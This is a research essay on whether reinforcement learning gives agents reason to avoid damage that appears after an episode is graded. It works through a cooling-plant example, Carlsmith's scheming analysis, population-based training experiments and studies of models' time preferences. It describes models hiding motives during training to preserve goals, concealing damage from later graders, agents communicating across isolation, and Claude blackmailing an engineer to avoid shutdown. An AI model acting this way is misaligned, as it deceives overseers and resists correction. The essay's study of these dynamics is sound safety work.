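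Giving a flat penalty to attempts that reach a limit, or masking them out of training, can also hide damage the agent did before the limit. Suppose two attempts run out of time, one after wrecking a database and the other only because it was slow. A flat penalty gives both the same score, and masking removes both, so the learner doesn't find out that wrecking the database was worse. T1's training avoids this by running the verifier even when the agent has reached a limit. The agent gets credit for whatever tests pass, and loses credit if it has broken something the tests cover.

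These are the settings of published systems, and closed commercial ones may differ. In March 2025 the DAPO team complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key technical details in what they published about o1 and R1. The team's first attempt with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model, so the missing details probably mattered.

### Chunks, cancelled runs and sessions

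T1's software can store a long run as several chunks, and it copies the run's final score to every chunk. In the plant example, suppose the learner receives the 100 steps as four chunks of 25, with the shortcut at step 60 in the third and the failure at step 90 in the fourth. With the copied score, the third chunk's score reflects the failure. If each chunk got only the rewards from its own steps, the third would show a gain of 1 unit, and the chunk boundary at step 75 would act as a new cutoff.

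The learner never trains on some runs. T1's agents have an hour per task, and the slowest runs would hold up the others. The system therefore launches 560 runs, trains on the first 512 to finish, and cancels the rest. Yang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the cancelled runs come disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task. Damage that shows up only in unusually long runs may therefore seldom affect training, even if a test for it exists. They suggest saving unfinished runs and continuing them later, but have not yet shown that this improves results.

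An episode is easy to confuse with a session. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out. A session is a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. One session can contain several episodes or none, and one episode can span several sessions if the system keeps its state between them.

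Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old backups and, an hour later in the same session, to restore a lost file. If training scores the two tasks separately, the grader has already approved the deletion by the time anyone notices that it removed the only copy of the file. Now suppose the agent works on a single repair over three sessions, and the grader tests only the finished work. If the tests catch a mistake from the first session, it counts in full, even if that session ended days earlier.

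## Can training reward effects that reach past the end of an episode?

What happens after an episode ends can still affect training. The next task may start on the same corroded plant, or the designer may train many agents for hundreds of episodes and keep only the best. In both cases, a harmful effect that appears after the episode can lower a later score. Whether it also changes what the agent learns depends on how training uses that score.

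### Named episodes and incentivized episodes

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user, that designers have decided to call an episode and reward at the end. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which the action's consequences can affect the training updates. A model loses reward for ignoring consequences within that period, but the updates don't discourage it from ignoring later ones.

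Training cannot reward effects that happen after the training run ends. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can depend on something that happens more than six months after an action. The incentivized episode is often much shorter, and Carlsmith thinks that finding its length requires examining the training process closely, preferably with experiments.

Training can reward effects over a longer span than the designer assumes. Suppose the designer treats the prediction of a single token as an episode. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, later positions in the text reuse internal results from earlier ones, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to reduce errors on later tokens. Training then rewards computation that helps predict tokens well beyond the next one.

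A reader commenting on Carlsmith's text objected that the concept of an episode is confused, because the only limit we can know by definition is the end of training. The reader would prefer the term "incentivizing episode", since we know which events drive the updates but not which goals those updates favour. If designers look for behaviour that indicates concern for next year and reward it within ten minutes, the training pushes the model to care about next year, even though nothing that happens then affects the updates. On this view, whether training favours a goal depends on how reliably the goal goes together with the rewarded behaviour, not on how directly the outcomes it concerns influence the updates.

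Carlsmith already concedes part of this objection. He describes a company that rewards a model now for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit, and accepts that one could naturally say this training directly pressures the model toward a long-term goal. He still places the goal beyond the episode, because the updates respond to the supervisors' predictions and not to the profits. The dispute is mainly about which goals training favours. The objection doesn't refute the narrower claim needed for late damage, which is that an update can't respond to a failure that hasn't happened yet, only to something that predicts it.

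A learned value function is one such predictor, but it doesn't clearly fit the definition. When Pardo and colleagues' one-legged robot leaned too far forward on the last step of an episode, the learner lowered the estimated value because of falls in other episodes, though this fall never happened. Training therefore punishes the lean, even though the fall is outside the incentivized episode on a strict reading.

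Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), written for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines an episode differently, as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. If a model does a task and then reviews its own work for a separate reward, one transcript contains two episodes. If several agents write parts of a program and receive one score for the result, several transcripts form one episode.

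This works well for language models that get one reward at the end. It works less well with a reward at every step, because each action's return then includes a different set of rewards. For example, the reward at step 70 counts toward the return of every action up to step 70, but not of any later action. Mallen acknowledges that "reward on the episode" is ill-defined when rewards arrive at every step, and considers the return of each action instead.

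### A prisoner's dilemma with one's next step

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training could make an agent give up reward now for reward later even when its discount factor was zero. In their task, the agent either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating costs it half a unit immediately and earns it one unit on the next step. The rewards are:

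| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | +½ | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates receives a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −½. With an ordinary discounted return, cooperating gives the higher return if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should defect, and Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as failing the test.

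Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates now, and q the probability that it cooperated on the previous step. Its expected reward is

```
q − p/2 − 1/2
```

If q is fixed, more cooperation lowers the reward. If q rises along with p, the reward becomes (p − 1)/2, so more cooperation raises it. The training methods gave different results because some hold q fixed and others don't.

Plain policy gradient treats the agent's previous action as fixed. The agent in this test can't observe that action, but whichever it was, defecting now earns half a unit more reward than cooperating. The average update at γ = 0 therefore always makes cooperation less likely. In the experiments, agents trained this way almost never learned to cooperate.

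Carlsmith wonders whether good luck could upset this argument. Suppose an agent each day either takes 1 unit for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. If it does each half the time, it expects 5.5 units per day. On a day after cooperation, cooperating earns 10, which is more than expected, so the update reinforces it. But defecting would have earned 11 and been reinforced more. On a day after defection, both actions earn less than expected, and the update discourages cooperation more than defection. A single update can therefore reinforce cooperation, but on average the policy moves toward defection, whatever the agent did the day before.

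### Selection between agents

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners were scored by their reward on the last of the T steps. Each learner still used γ = 0, but the learners often cooperated when the population was large and T was small.

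Selection compares whole policies, and each policy's score depends partly on what it did one step earlier. A learner that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so q rises and falls with p.

A longer horizon is part of the explanation, since benefits that arrive within the interval can affect the score. But cooperation also appeared at T = 1, when selection took place after every single step. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one of them switches to defection. They describe the first two steps. The other rows apply the same rules until nothing changes any more:

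| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Other three | Replacement after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a copy of learner 1 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, +½ | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a copy of learner 2 |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces learner 1 again |
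| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Learner 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces learner 2 again |

They write that the cycle repeats after step 2, but at step 3 both defectors suffer from their own earlier defections. Wherever defection arrives, it earns the top score for one step and a bad score after that. The example leaves out the learners' own updates, which keep pushing them toward defection.

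To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximized total reward over the last T steps. This produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1, so the longer horizon alone seems to have caused it here.

One remedy is context swapping. With N learners and N copies of the environment, learner i moves to copy (i + t) mod N at step t. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, raising a competitor's score. If N is larger than the selection interval T, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without selection, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and T = 1.

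Selection caused similar behaviour in a prediction task with no actions in the usual sense. A learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped being random on the next step and became easier to predict. Ordinary training kept predictions close to zero, while population-based training often produced learners that made a larger error now in exchange for a smaller one later. Context swapping reduced this behaviour here too.

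### Cooperation through correlated estimates

Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any outer selection. At γ = 0, the Q-value of an action is just the average reward that the action has earned so far. The agent took the action with the higher average, except that it chose at random 10% of the time. It therefore took its preferred action on 95% of steps. If it keeps the same preference for a long time, the average rewards during that period are:

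| Period | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers to cooperate | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| Agent prefers to defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defection is better by half a unit in each row. But the agent takes each action mostly in periods when it prefers that action. Its overall averages can therefore be closer to −0.05 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, which makes cooperation look better.

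While the agent cooperates, its occasional random defections earn about half a unit and raise its estimate of the value of defecting. It then starts to defect regularly and loses half a unit per step, so the estimate falls again. If the agent returns to cooperation soon enough, its estimate for cooperating has hardly changed. But if it keeps defecting for long, its occasional attempts to cooperate lose a whole unit each, and it settles on defection.

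In three of the first five runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. Over all 30 runs, ten agents mostly cooperated, and their estimates for cooperating and defecting were both about −0.07. The others learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. Cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended some runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. With context swapping, cooperation did not become the majority behaviour in any run.

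The result depends on a special start, in which the researchers gave each agent an artificial memory of one defection that had earned −½ and set its previous action to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect frequent failures in ordinary Q-learning.

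Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) provide independent support for the mechanism in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, which analyzes separate Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Each learner mostly experiences cooperation when the other is also cooperating, and it very slowly revises its estimate for the action it seldom takes. The learners then go through cycles in which they cooperate most of the time, without any strategy of rewarding or punishing each other. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the effect disappears if a learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, and show that it also disappears if the learner gets enough feedback about actions it did not take.

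### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click and put one article at the top. Showing an article type made that user type more interested in it. User types that liked what they saw visited more often, and the others visited less. The network could therefore become more accurate because it learned to predict clicks or because its users became easier to predict.

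With population-based training, 20 networks competed on accuracy every ten steps. They became accurate faster than with ordinary training, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up almost the whole audience. Population-based training was associated with larger changes than ordinary training only among the more accurate networks, and with smaller changes at accuracies below about 60%.

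Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this environment because the 20 audiences become increasingly different, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the same behaviour is best in every copy of the environment. The simulation is crude and assumes that recommendations change users, so we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect on real sites. But the results suggest that swapping will be hard to use where each agent changes its environment in a different way.

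### Language models and later attempts

One of the three researchers later proposed running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models, in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*. The proposal includes no results. The researcher considers either explaining the game in a prompt or fine-tuning the model on the game with γ = 0, and prefers fine-tuning because the test is meant for learning algorithms rather than finished models. Cooperation would still be hard to interpret, since the model might only be imitating people who plan ahead. A capable model might also recognize the test, because the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

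Other researchers have made language-model agents value later episodes on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave an agent up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the environment returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps a record of what happened and a written reflection on it. In their method, LaMer, the return of an action in attempt n is

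```
G_t^(n) = g_t^(n) + Σ_{m>n} γ_traj^(m−n) g_0^(m)
```

Here g_t^(n) is the usual return within the attempt, g_0^(m) is the whole return of a later attempt m, and γ_traj is a discount factor applied per attempt. At the paper's usual setting of γ_traj = 0.6, a success on the third attempt is weighted by 0.36 when it is credited to actions in the first. The incentivized episode therefore covers all three attempts, although the intuitive episode is a single attempt.

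They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on three tasks and compared it with the best of several ordinary reinforcement learning methods:

| Task | Success on first attempt, LaMer | Same, best ordinary method | Success within three attempts, LaMer | Same, best ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 42.4% | 41.6% | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| MineSweeper | 44.1% | 52.0% | 74.4% | 55.1% |
| Webshop | 67.8% | 73.4% | 89.1% | 75.2% |

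In MineSweeper and the simulated web shop, where some information is hidden at first, the agents did worse on the first attempt but much better within three attempts. We would expect this if they used the first attempt partly to gather information. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where the agent sees the whole board from the start, first-attempt success did not fall.

*MAGE* (2026), a later method inspired by LaMer, rewards each attempt for its improvement over the one before. With two attempts that score R₁ and R₂ and no discounting within an attempt, the return of the first is

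```
R₁ + γ_traj (R₂ − R₁)  =  (1 − γ_traj) R₁ + γ_traj R₂
```

If γ_traj were 0.6, the second attempt would count more toward the actions of the first than the first attempt's own score.

### Routes from one episode to the next

Episodes often affect one another without anyone planning it. A reset may leave behind files, altered settings or physical wear, and several agents may work on the same codebase. Agents that developers mean to isolate may also find ways to communicate. The evaluation organization METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents did this in an OpenAI evaluation, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports rare cases during training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) lists persistent memory, shared context and online learning as ways one running copy of a deployed model could influence others.

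Contact alone does not make a late cost count against the action that caused it. Suppose the plant runs in 100-step episodes, but nobody repairs it between them. The agent takes the shortcut at step 60, and the failure comes 50 steps later, at step 10 of the next episode. With γ = 1 within each episode, the shortcut's effect on the score that training uses is:

| How training uses the rewards | Effect of the shortcut |
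|---|---|
| Policy gradient with a separate return for each episode | +1 |
| Return that includes the next episode at a weight of 0.6 | −299 |
| Selection by total reward over both episodes, each controller keeps its own plant | −499 |
| The same selection, but controllers swap plants between episodes | +1, and another controller loses 500 |

In the first row, the failure does lower a later reward, but training discourages only the actions in the second episode. Similarly, if an agent breaks a function in shared code during one task and another agent fails a later task because of it, the updates discourage what the second agent did, even if both agents are the same model. Training might teach the model to check code it inherits, but not to leave better code behind. For that, the two tasks would have to share a reward, which would make them one episode by Mallen's definition.

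GRPO compares each attempt with the group average, which can remove the penalty or even reverse its effect. If eight attempts start from copies of the same corroded plant, all of them lose 500 units and the loss cancels out. If they take turns on one plant and one attempt's shortcut ruins the next, the attempt that took the shortcut gains about 63 units relative to the group average.

The selection in the third row can happen without a formal algorithm. Carlsmith gives the example of 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, with ordinary training along the way. The designer then keeps the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. Researchers also select in this way when they try several learning algorithms and keep the one that works best, as do developers when they choose between finished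 models. If a plant owner runs two controllers for a month before choosing one, the owner can base the choice on failures that no single episode contained.

Carlsmith expects most such selection to be much weaker than gradient descent. Choosing one agent out of 1,000 provides about ten bits of information, as much as ten yes-or-no answers, whereas gradient descent adjusts the agent after every batch of experience. But weak selection may matter more when gradient descent barely favors one behavior over another, as when the shortcut gains only 1 unit within the episode.

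All of these routes work through later rewards, or through some other score that people use to choose between agents. Damage has no effect through them if it appears after the last update and the last choice, or if it lowers no score. If the shortcut's only harm is a poisoned river that nobody measures, a controller that takes it in every episode will be 100 units ahead after 100 episodes, at 1 unit per episode. A longer comparison makes the owner more likely to choose that controller.

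## Would a trained agent ignore damage it foresees after the episode?

Suppose that the plant's agent knows a skipped flush will cause a failure, and also knows that the failure will come too late to affect any reward, any update or any choice between agents. A short argument concludes that the agent will be indifferent to this late damage:

1. Updates depend only on rewards that somebody computes by the grading time, and on estimates learned from such rewards.
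2. Late damage appears after the last of these rewards, so the rewards are the same whether or not it happens.
3. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the agent to avoid late damage.
4. The trained agent therefore does not care about late damage.

The first three steps hold unless training includes a proxy for the failure, such as a corrosion test at step 100 or a value estimate learned from other episodes. Even if they hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent may value things that reinforcement learning never taught it to value.

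### What a precaution costs

Training can also work against an agent that avoids late damage. Suppose that at step 60 the agent can add a corrosion inhibitor to the coolant, at a cost of 0.2 units of output. The inhibitor prevents a failure at step 150, which is 50 steps after the episode ends. Let p be the probability that the agent adds it, J₀ the expected return without it, and L the loss from the failure. Then

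```
training objective:  J₀ − 0.2p
owner's result:      J₀ − 0.2p − (1 − p) L
```

The training objective does not include the loss L. If L is 500 units, an agent that always adds the inhibitor leaves the owner 499.8 units better off than one that never does, but it scores 0.2 units lower on the training objective. If L is 5 million units, it still scores 0.2 units lower.

Carlsmith similarly argues that training penalizes a model for having goals that extend past the episode whenever it gives up reward to pursue them. He makes one exception, for a model that deliberately scores well in training to protect its goals.

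The pressure against the inhibitor is weak, however. If attempts at the same task differ for other reasons by a standard deviation of 20 units, the inhibitor puts an attempt only 0.01 standard deviations behind. The pressure also depends on how often the agent already takes the precaution. In the simplest case, a single parameter θ sets the log-odds of adding the inhibitor, and the expected policy-gradient update is

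```
Δθ = −0.2 η p (1 − p)
```

When p is close to 1, the factor p(1 − p) is tiny, because there are hardly any attempts without the inhibitor to compare with. With a learning rate η of 1, the habit wears off at these speeds:

| Share of attempts with the inhibitor at the start | Updates until the share falls to half |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 66 |
| 99% | about 540 |
| 99.9% | about 5,060 |

A precaution that lowered the reward by 2 units would disappear ten times as fast. Under GRPO, if 99.9% of attempts use the inhibitor and each group has eight attempts, fewer than one group in a hundred contains an attempt without it for comparison.

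These figures only illustrate the pattern, because a real network uses the same parameters in many situations. But nothing in this objective pushes the share back up, so the agent's behavior at the end of a finite training run depends heavily on its behavior at the start.

### Three agents that foresee the same failure

An agent that starts from random weights and learns only from the plant's rewards may accurately predict the failure at step 150, but that prediction alone gives it no reason to avoid the failure. If it plans by adding up predicted rewards, it stops adding at step 100, when the episode ends.

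Any concern such an agent has about later damage must be a by-product of the rewards it received. For example, failures within the episode reduced its reward, so it might have learned to keep the lines in good condition generally, and might still do so at step 60. When it can tell that a failure would come after the episode ends, the 0.2 units work against this habit.

Suppose an agent understands its training and wants as much reward as possible on the current episode. It would accept a failure of any size at step 150 for any gain before step 100, even 0.01 units. If using the inhibitor did not reduce its reward, the agent would have no reason to prefer either choice.

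Uncertainty about the grading time could still make the reward seeker careful. If q is the probability that somebody will compute the reward after the failure and subtract the 500 units, adding the inhibitor increases the expected reward when 500q exceeds 0.2, so q only needs to exceed 0.04%.

This might help once the agent is deployed and can't be sure when anyone will evaluate its work. Redwood Research thinks it is unclear how reward seekers would behave in deployment, but plausible that they would act as though still in training. Developers might also keep training them during deployment. However, thousands of episodes graded at step 100 would teach the agent that later grading is very unlikely.

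Unlike an agent trained from scratch, a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins, including many discussions of delayed harm and who is to blame for it. Developers often add character training, which teaches the model to behave like a particular kind of assistant. If the model is already averse to wrecking the plant, reinforcement learning only has to preserve that aversion.

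The model might then keep its concern if precautions rarely came up in training or reduced reward too little to matter. It might lose the concern where acting on it repeatedly reduced reward. Or it might apply the concern unevenly, for instance by warning a user about corrosion but skipping the inhibitor when it runs the plant itself.

### Goals other than the reward

Reward can shape an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal. Suppose a person rewards a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Just before the reward, the robot's network is presumably processing information about the trash and the bin, and the update strengthens those computations. The update strengthens the thought "this will earn me reward" only if the robot already had that thought and it contributed to the action.

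Training selects for agents that get high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as trash ending up in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, but people want many other things.

On this view, the plant's agent could end up valuing clean cooling lines and flush them regardless of when it is graded. It could equally end up valuing high output, or have only habits. The argument gives a reason to doubt that the agent will care only about reward, but it doesn't show that the agent will care about damage.

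A prominent proponent of this argument conceded in 2025 that it did not account for an effect of language-model pretraining. A pretrained model may already think about reward early in reinforcement learning, and training may then reinforce those thoughts, though whether this happens is an empirical question.

Carlsmith describes two ways a model could acquire goals that extend beyond the episode. First, such a goal could arise naturally. A model trained to collect gold coins might come to want gold coins over all time, because it doesn't yet know about episodes or has had few opportunities to give up coins now for more coins later. Second, training could favour a long-term goal because of the behaviour it motivates. A model with such a goal has a reason to score well, so that training doesn't change its goal and developers deploy it. Updates then reinforce the goal along with the high-scoring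 behaviour.

A goal without a time limit protects the plant only if the damage matters to that goal. An agent that wants gold coins over all time would have no reason to prevent a river from being poisoned if the poison didn't affect its coins. An agent that wants the plant to run well indefinitely would prevent the failure at step 150. But each precaution would lower its reward by 0.2 units, so training would tend to weaken the goal unless the agent foresaw this and skipped the precautions during training.

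Models that do seek reward may also differ in whose reward they seek. One tentative forecast from 2026 gives these probabilities for near-future reward seekers:

| What the model seeks | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode only | 55% |
| Reward on other episodes too, with the motive hidden during training to preserve it | 25% |
| Reward on other episodes too, without hiding it | 20% |

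A trained agent might value rewards outside its own episode. People writing about AI usually refer to a model by a single name, so a model might regard the rewards of all its copies as its own. Training rarely penalizes this because current training episodes have little contact with each other.

More interaction between episodes would favour the narrower motive of wanting reward only within the current episode. For example, developers may train a model to confess in a separate episode to any cheating on an earlier task. A model that wants reward across episodes might keep quiet to protect a useful trick, and would then score worse in the confession episode. The forecast gives the narrower motive the highest probability mainly because near-future models probably won't be good at hiding their motives, their concept of themselves seems easy to change, and some interaction between episodes seems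 likely.

These percentages apply only if the model seeks reward, so they aren't estimates of how likely a model is to ignore late damage. The wider motives also wouldn't amount to concern about the damage itself. A model that wants reward on every episode would prevent a failure that lowers its score in the next one, but it would still ignore the river if no reward in any episode reflected the pollution. If a later grader might find the damage, the model could protect its reward as effectively by hiding the damage as by preventing it.

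Redwood Research also describes influence seekers, which want to keep shaping what the AI does, even if that means getting less reward. In the plant, such an agent would have a reason to prevent damage that might lead the owner to replace it, but not damage that nobody would trace to it.

### How language models weigh time

To find out whether language models care about later outcomes, researchers have mostly asked them about money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and a different amount after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later amount that a model considered equal to $1,000 now. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the results closely matched a hyperbolic curve, in which a delay of d multiplies the value by

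```
1 / (1 + k d)
```

Exponential discounting, which a discount factor produces, fitted poorly. As model size increased, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. The comparison left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

The shape of the curve matters a lot over long delays. Suppose both curves give a loss one year away half its full weight. At 50 years, the hyperbolic weight is still about 2%, while the exponential weight is below a trillionth of a percent. In the plant example, an agent using the exponential curve would give up 0.2 units to prevent a 500-unit failure only if the failure was less than about 11 years away. With the hyperbolic curve, it would do so for failures up to about 2,500 years away.

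GPT-4o's answers gave weight to money five years away, although no training episode could have lasted that long. The cutoff of its training episodes evidently did not carry over to these answers. Their discounting more likely came from human text, since people also tend to discount hyperbolically.

A transcript in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) supports the same conclusion. A model had chosen between up to 20 cents sooner and 20 cents in four weeks. When asked how it had decided, it denied having preferences of its own, referred to research on human impatience, and said it had estimated where a typical person would switch between the two options. This explanation may not reflect how the model actually chose. If it does, the choice is evidence of what the model knows about people, but little evidence of what it would do in the plant.

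Language models usually appear patient. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven of them with people in 53 countries and found that the models were toward the patient end. Four gave answers implying that money is worth more the later it comes, which makes little economic sense. In *EconEvals* (2025), Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more patient and more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when choosing between money now and more money in a year.

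*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the models' discount rates at a third to an eighth of the human rate, k, which it gives as about 0.013. If time is measured in days, as is usual for the questionnaire used, a delayed payment loses half its value for people after 77 days and for the models after roughly 230 to 615 days. Reasoning step by step before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

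Models also answered 960 investment questions that tested whether they could use an explicit deadline. Each question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. In 95 to 100% of cases, the best commercial models chose the sum that would arrive in time. The horizon that a capable model uses may therefore depend on the prompt as well as on its training.

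Researchers can also change this preference without new rewards. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the small model's internal activity, which multiplied its odds of preferring a long-term completion by about 3.4.

An agent that discounts future rewards should choose a later payment more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay grows. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not show this pattern, including several that reason before answering.

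Even a perfectly consistent answer about money would be limited evidence of how an agent weighs late damage. People prefer money early partly because they can invest it, but that is no reason to care less about a poisoned river if the fish will die next year instead of now. The questions also concern payments to the chooser, while late damage often falls on someone else.

### Whether earlier values survive reinforcement learning

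Reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken a trait that no reward refers to. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be how strongly an output shows the trait, T the average of s over the model's outputs, and ω the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of an output. If each output keeps its score, then

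```
ΔT = Cov(ω, s)
```

The trait becomes more common if the outputs that show it gain probability, whether or not the trait earned the reward. In the plant example, suppose half the attempts include the inhibitor, and an update multiplies their probability by 0.98 and that of the others by 1.02. The covariance between including the inhibitor and the multiplier is −0.01, so the share of attempts that include it falls from 50% to 49%.

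The covariance can also be positive. Suppose the agent makes fewer ordinary mistakes in the attempts where it adds the inhibitor, which gains it 3 units. Adding the inhibitor loses 0.2 units, so those attempts still come out 2.8 units ahead, and training makes the inhibitor more common. But as the agent learns to avoid the mistakes in all its attempts, the 3-unit advantage disappears and the 0.2-unit disadvantage remains. Concern about late damage could therefore increase early in training and decline later.

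Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They gave some actions a trait that had no effect on reward but was correlated with the quality that did affect it. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, training could not produce it. Likewise, training could not produce concern for late damage in an agent that begins with none.

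They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests after only 100 training updates. Following the suggestion was itself an easy way to earn reward, so the experiment shows that a bad habit can spread quickly when it is rewarded. It provides less evidence about traits that merely accompany good answers.

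Character training has had some success at giving models values that apply in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning.

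Examples in which Claude advised a user about the user's own dilemma worked just as well with about 1/28 of the text. In a separate experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The same research contains evidence that models apply their values unevenly. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and did not carry over well to situations where the model acted through software tools. In one test, the model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. A model might likewise give good advice about corroded cooling lines but fail to apply it when running a plant itself.

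To test whether the improvements last, the team prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and trained them further with reinforcement learning. The advantages of the constitution training persisted. But the team had chosen training environments that target harmlessness, so acting on the trained values also earned reward. In the plant, the agent gets 0.2 units less reward each time it acts on its concern. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in environments that encourage this.

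The harder test would be long training on tasks unrelated to harm. In its work on automating alignment training, Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

That training can be extensive. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. Over that many attempts, even a slight pressure can affect behavior, provided that precautions against late damage come up often enough in the tasks.

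Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have also directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up prohibited actions. These incidents happened despite character training, but we can't tell from them whether reinforcement learning had weakened an earlier concern or whether that concern had never covered such cases.

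Values can also pass from one model to the next before any reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had only had this kind of training. Removing the suspicious examples often failed to remove the trait. Keeping the same prompts but having a different model write the answers helped with two of the traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario. If this also holds for concern about damage after the episode, a model that lost that concern during reinforcement learning could pass its indifference on to its successors through answers that look harmless.

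### Measuring care for late damage

The questions about money involve delay but no harm, and the harm in the blackmail scenarios does not come after grading. To measure directly whether a model cares about late damage, researchers would have to test the same model on ordinary tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Each task would offer a precaution with a small drawback, and the damage it could prevent would come before grading in one version and after grading in the other.

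If the model took fewer precautions in both versions after training, it would have become more careless in general. If it took fewer only when the damage came after grading, its behaviour would have adapted to the cutoff. The researchers would also have to check that the model foresees the damage, for example by asking a separate copy what the action will lead to. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. That framework might help separate the effect of the reward lost by taking the precaution from the effect of traits that happen to accompany the precaution in such a test.

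Such a test is hard to make realistic enough, because a reward-seeking model will take the precaution if it assigns even a small probability to the researchers grading how careful it is.

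## Is an agent safer if it does not value what comes after the episode?

An agent that does not value anything after step 100 has no reason to prevent a failure at step 150, but it also has no reason to seek influence that it could use only from step 150 on. Some safety researchers would therefore keep an agent's horizon short.

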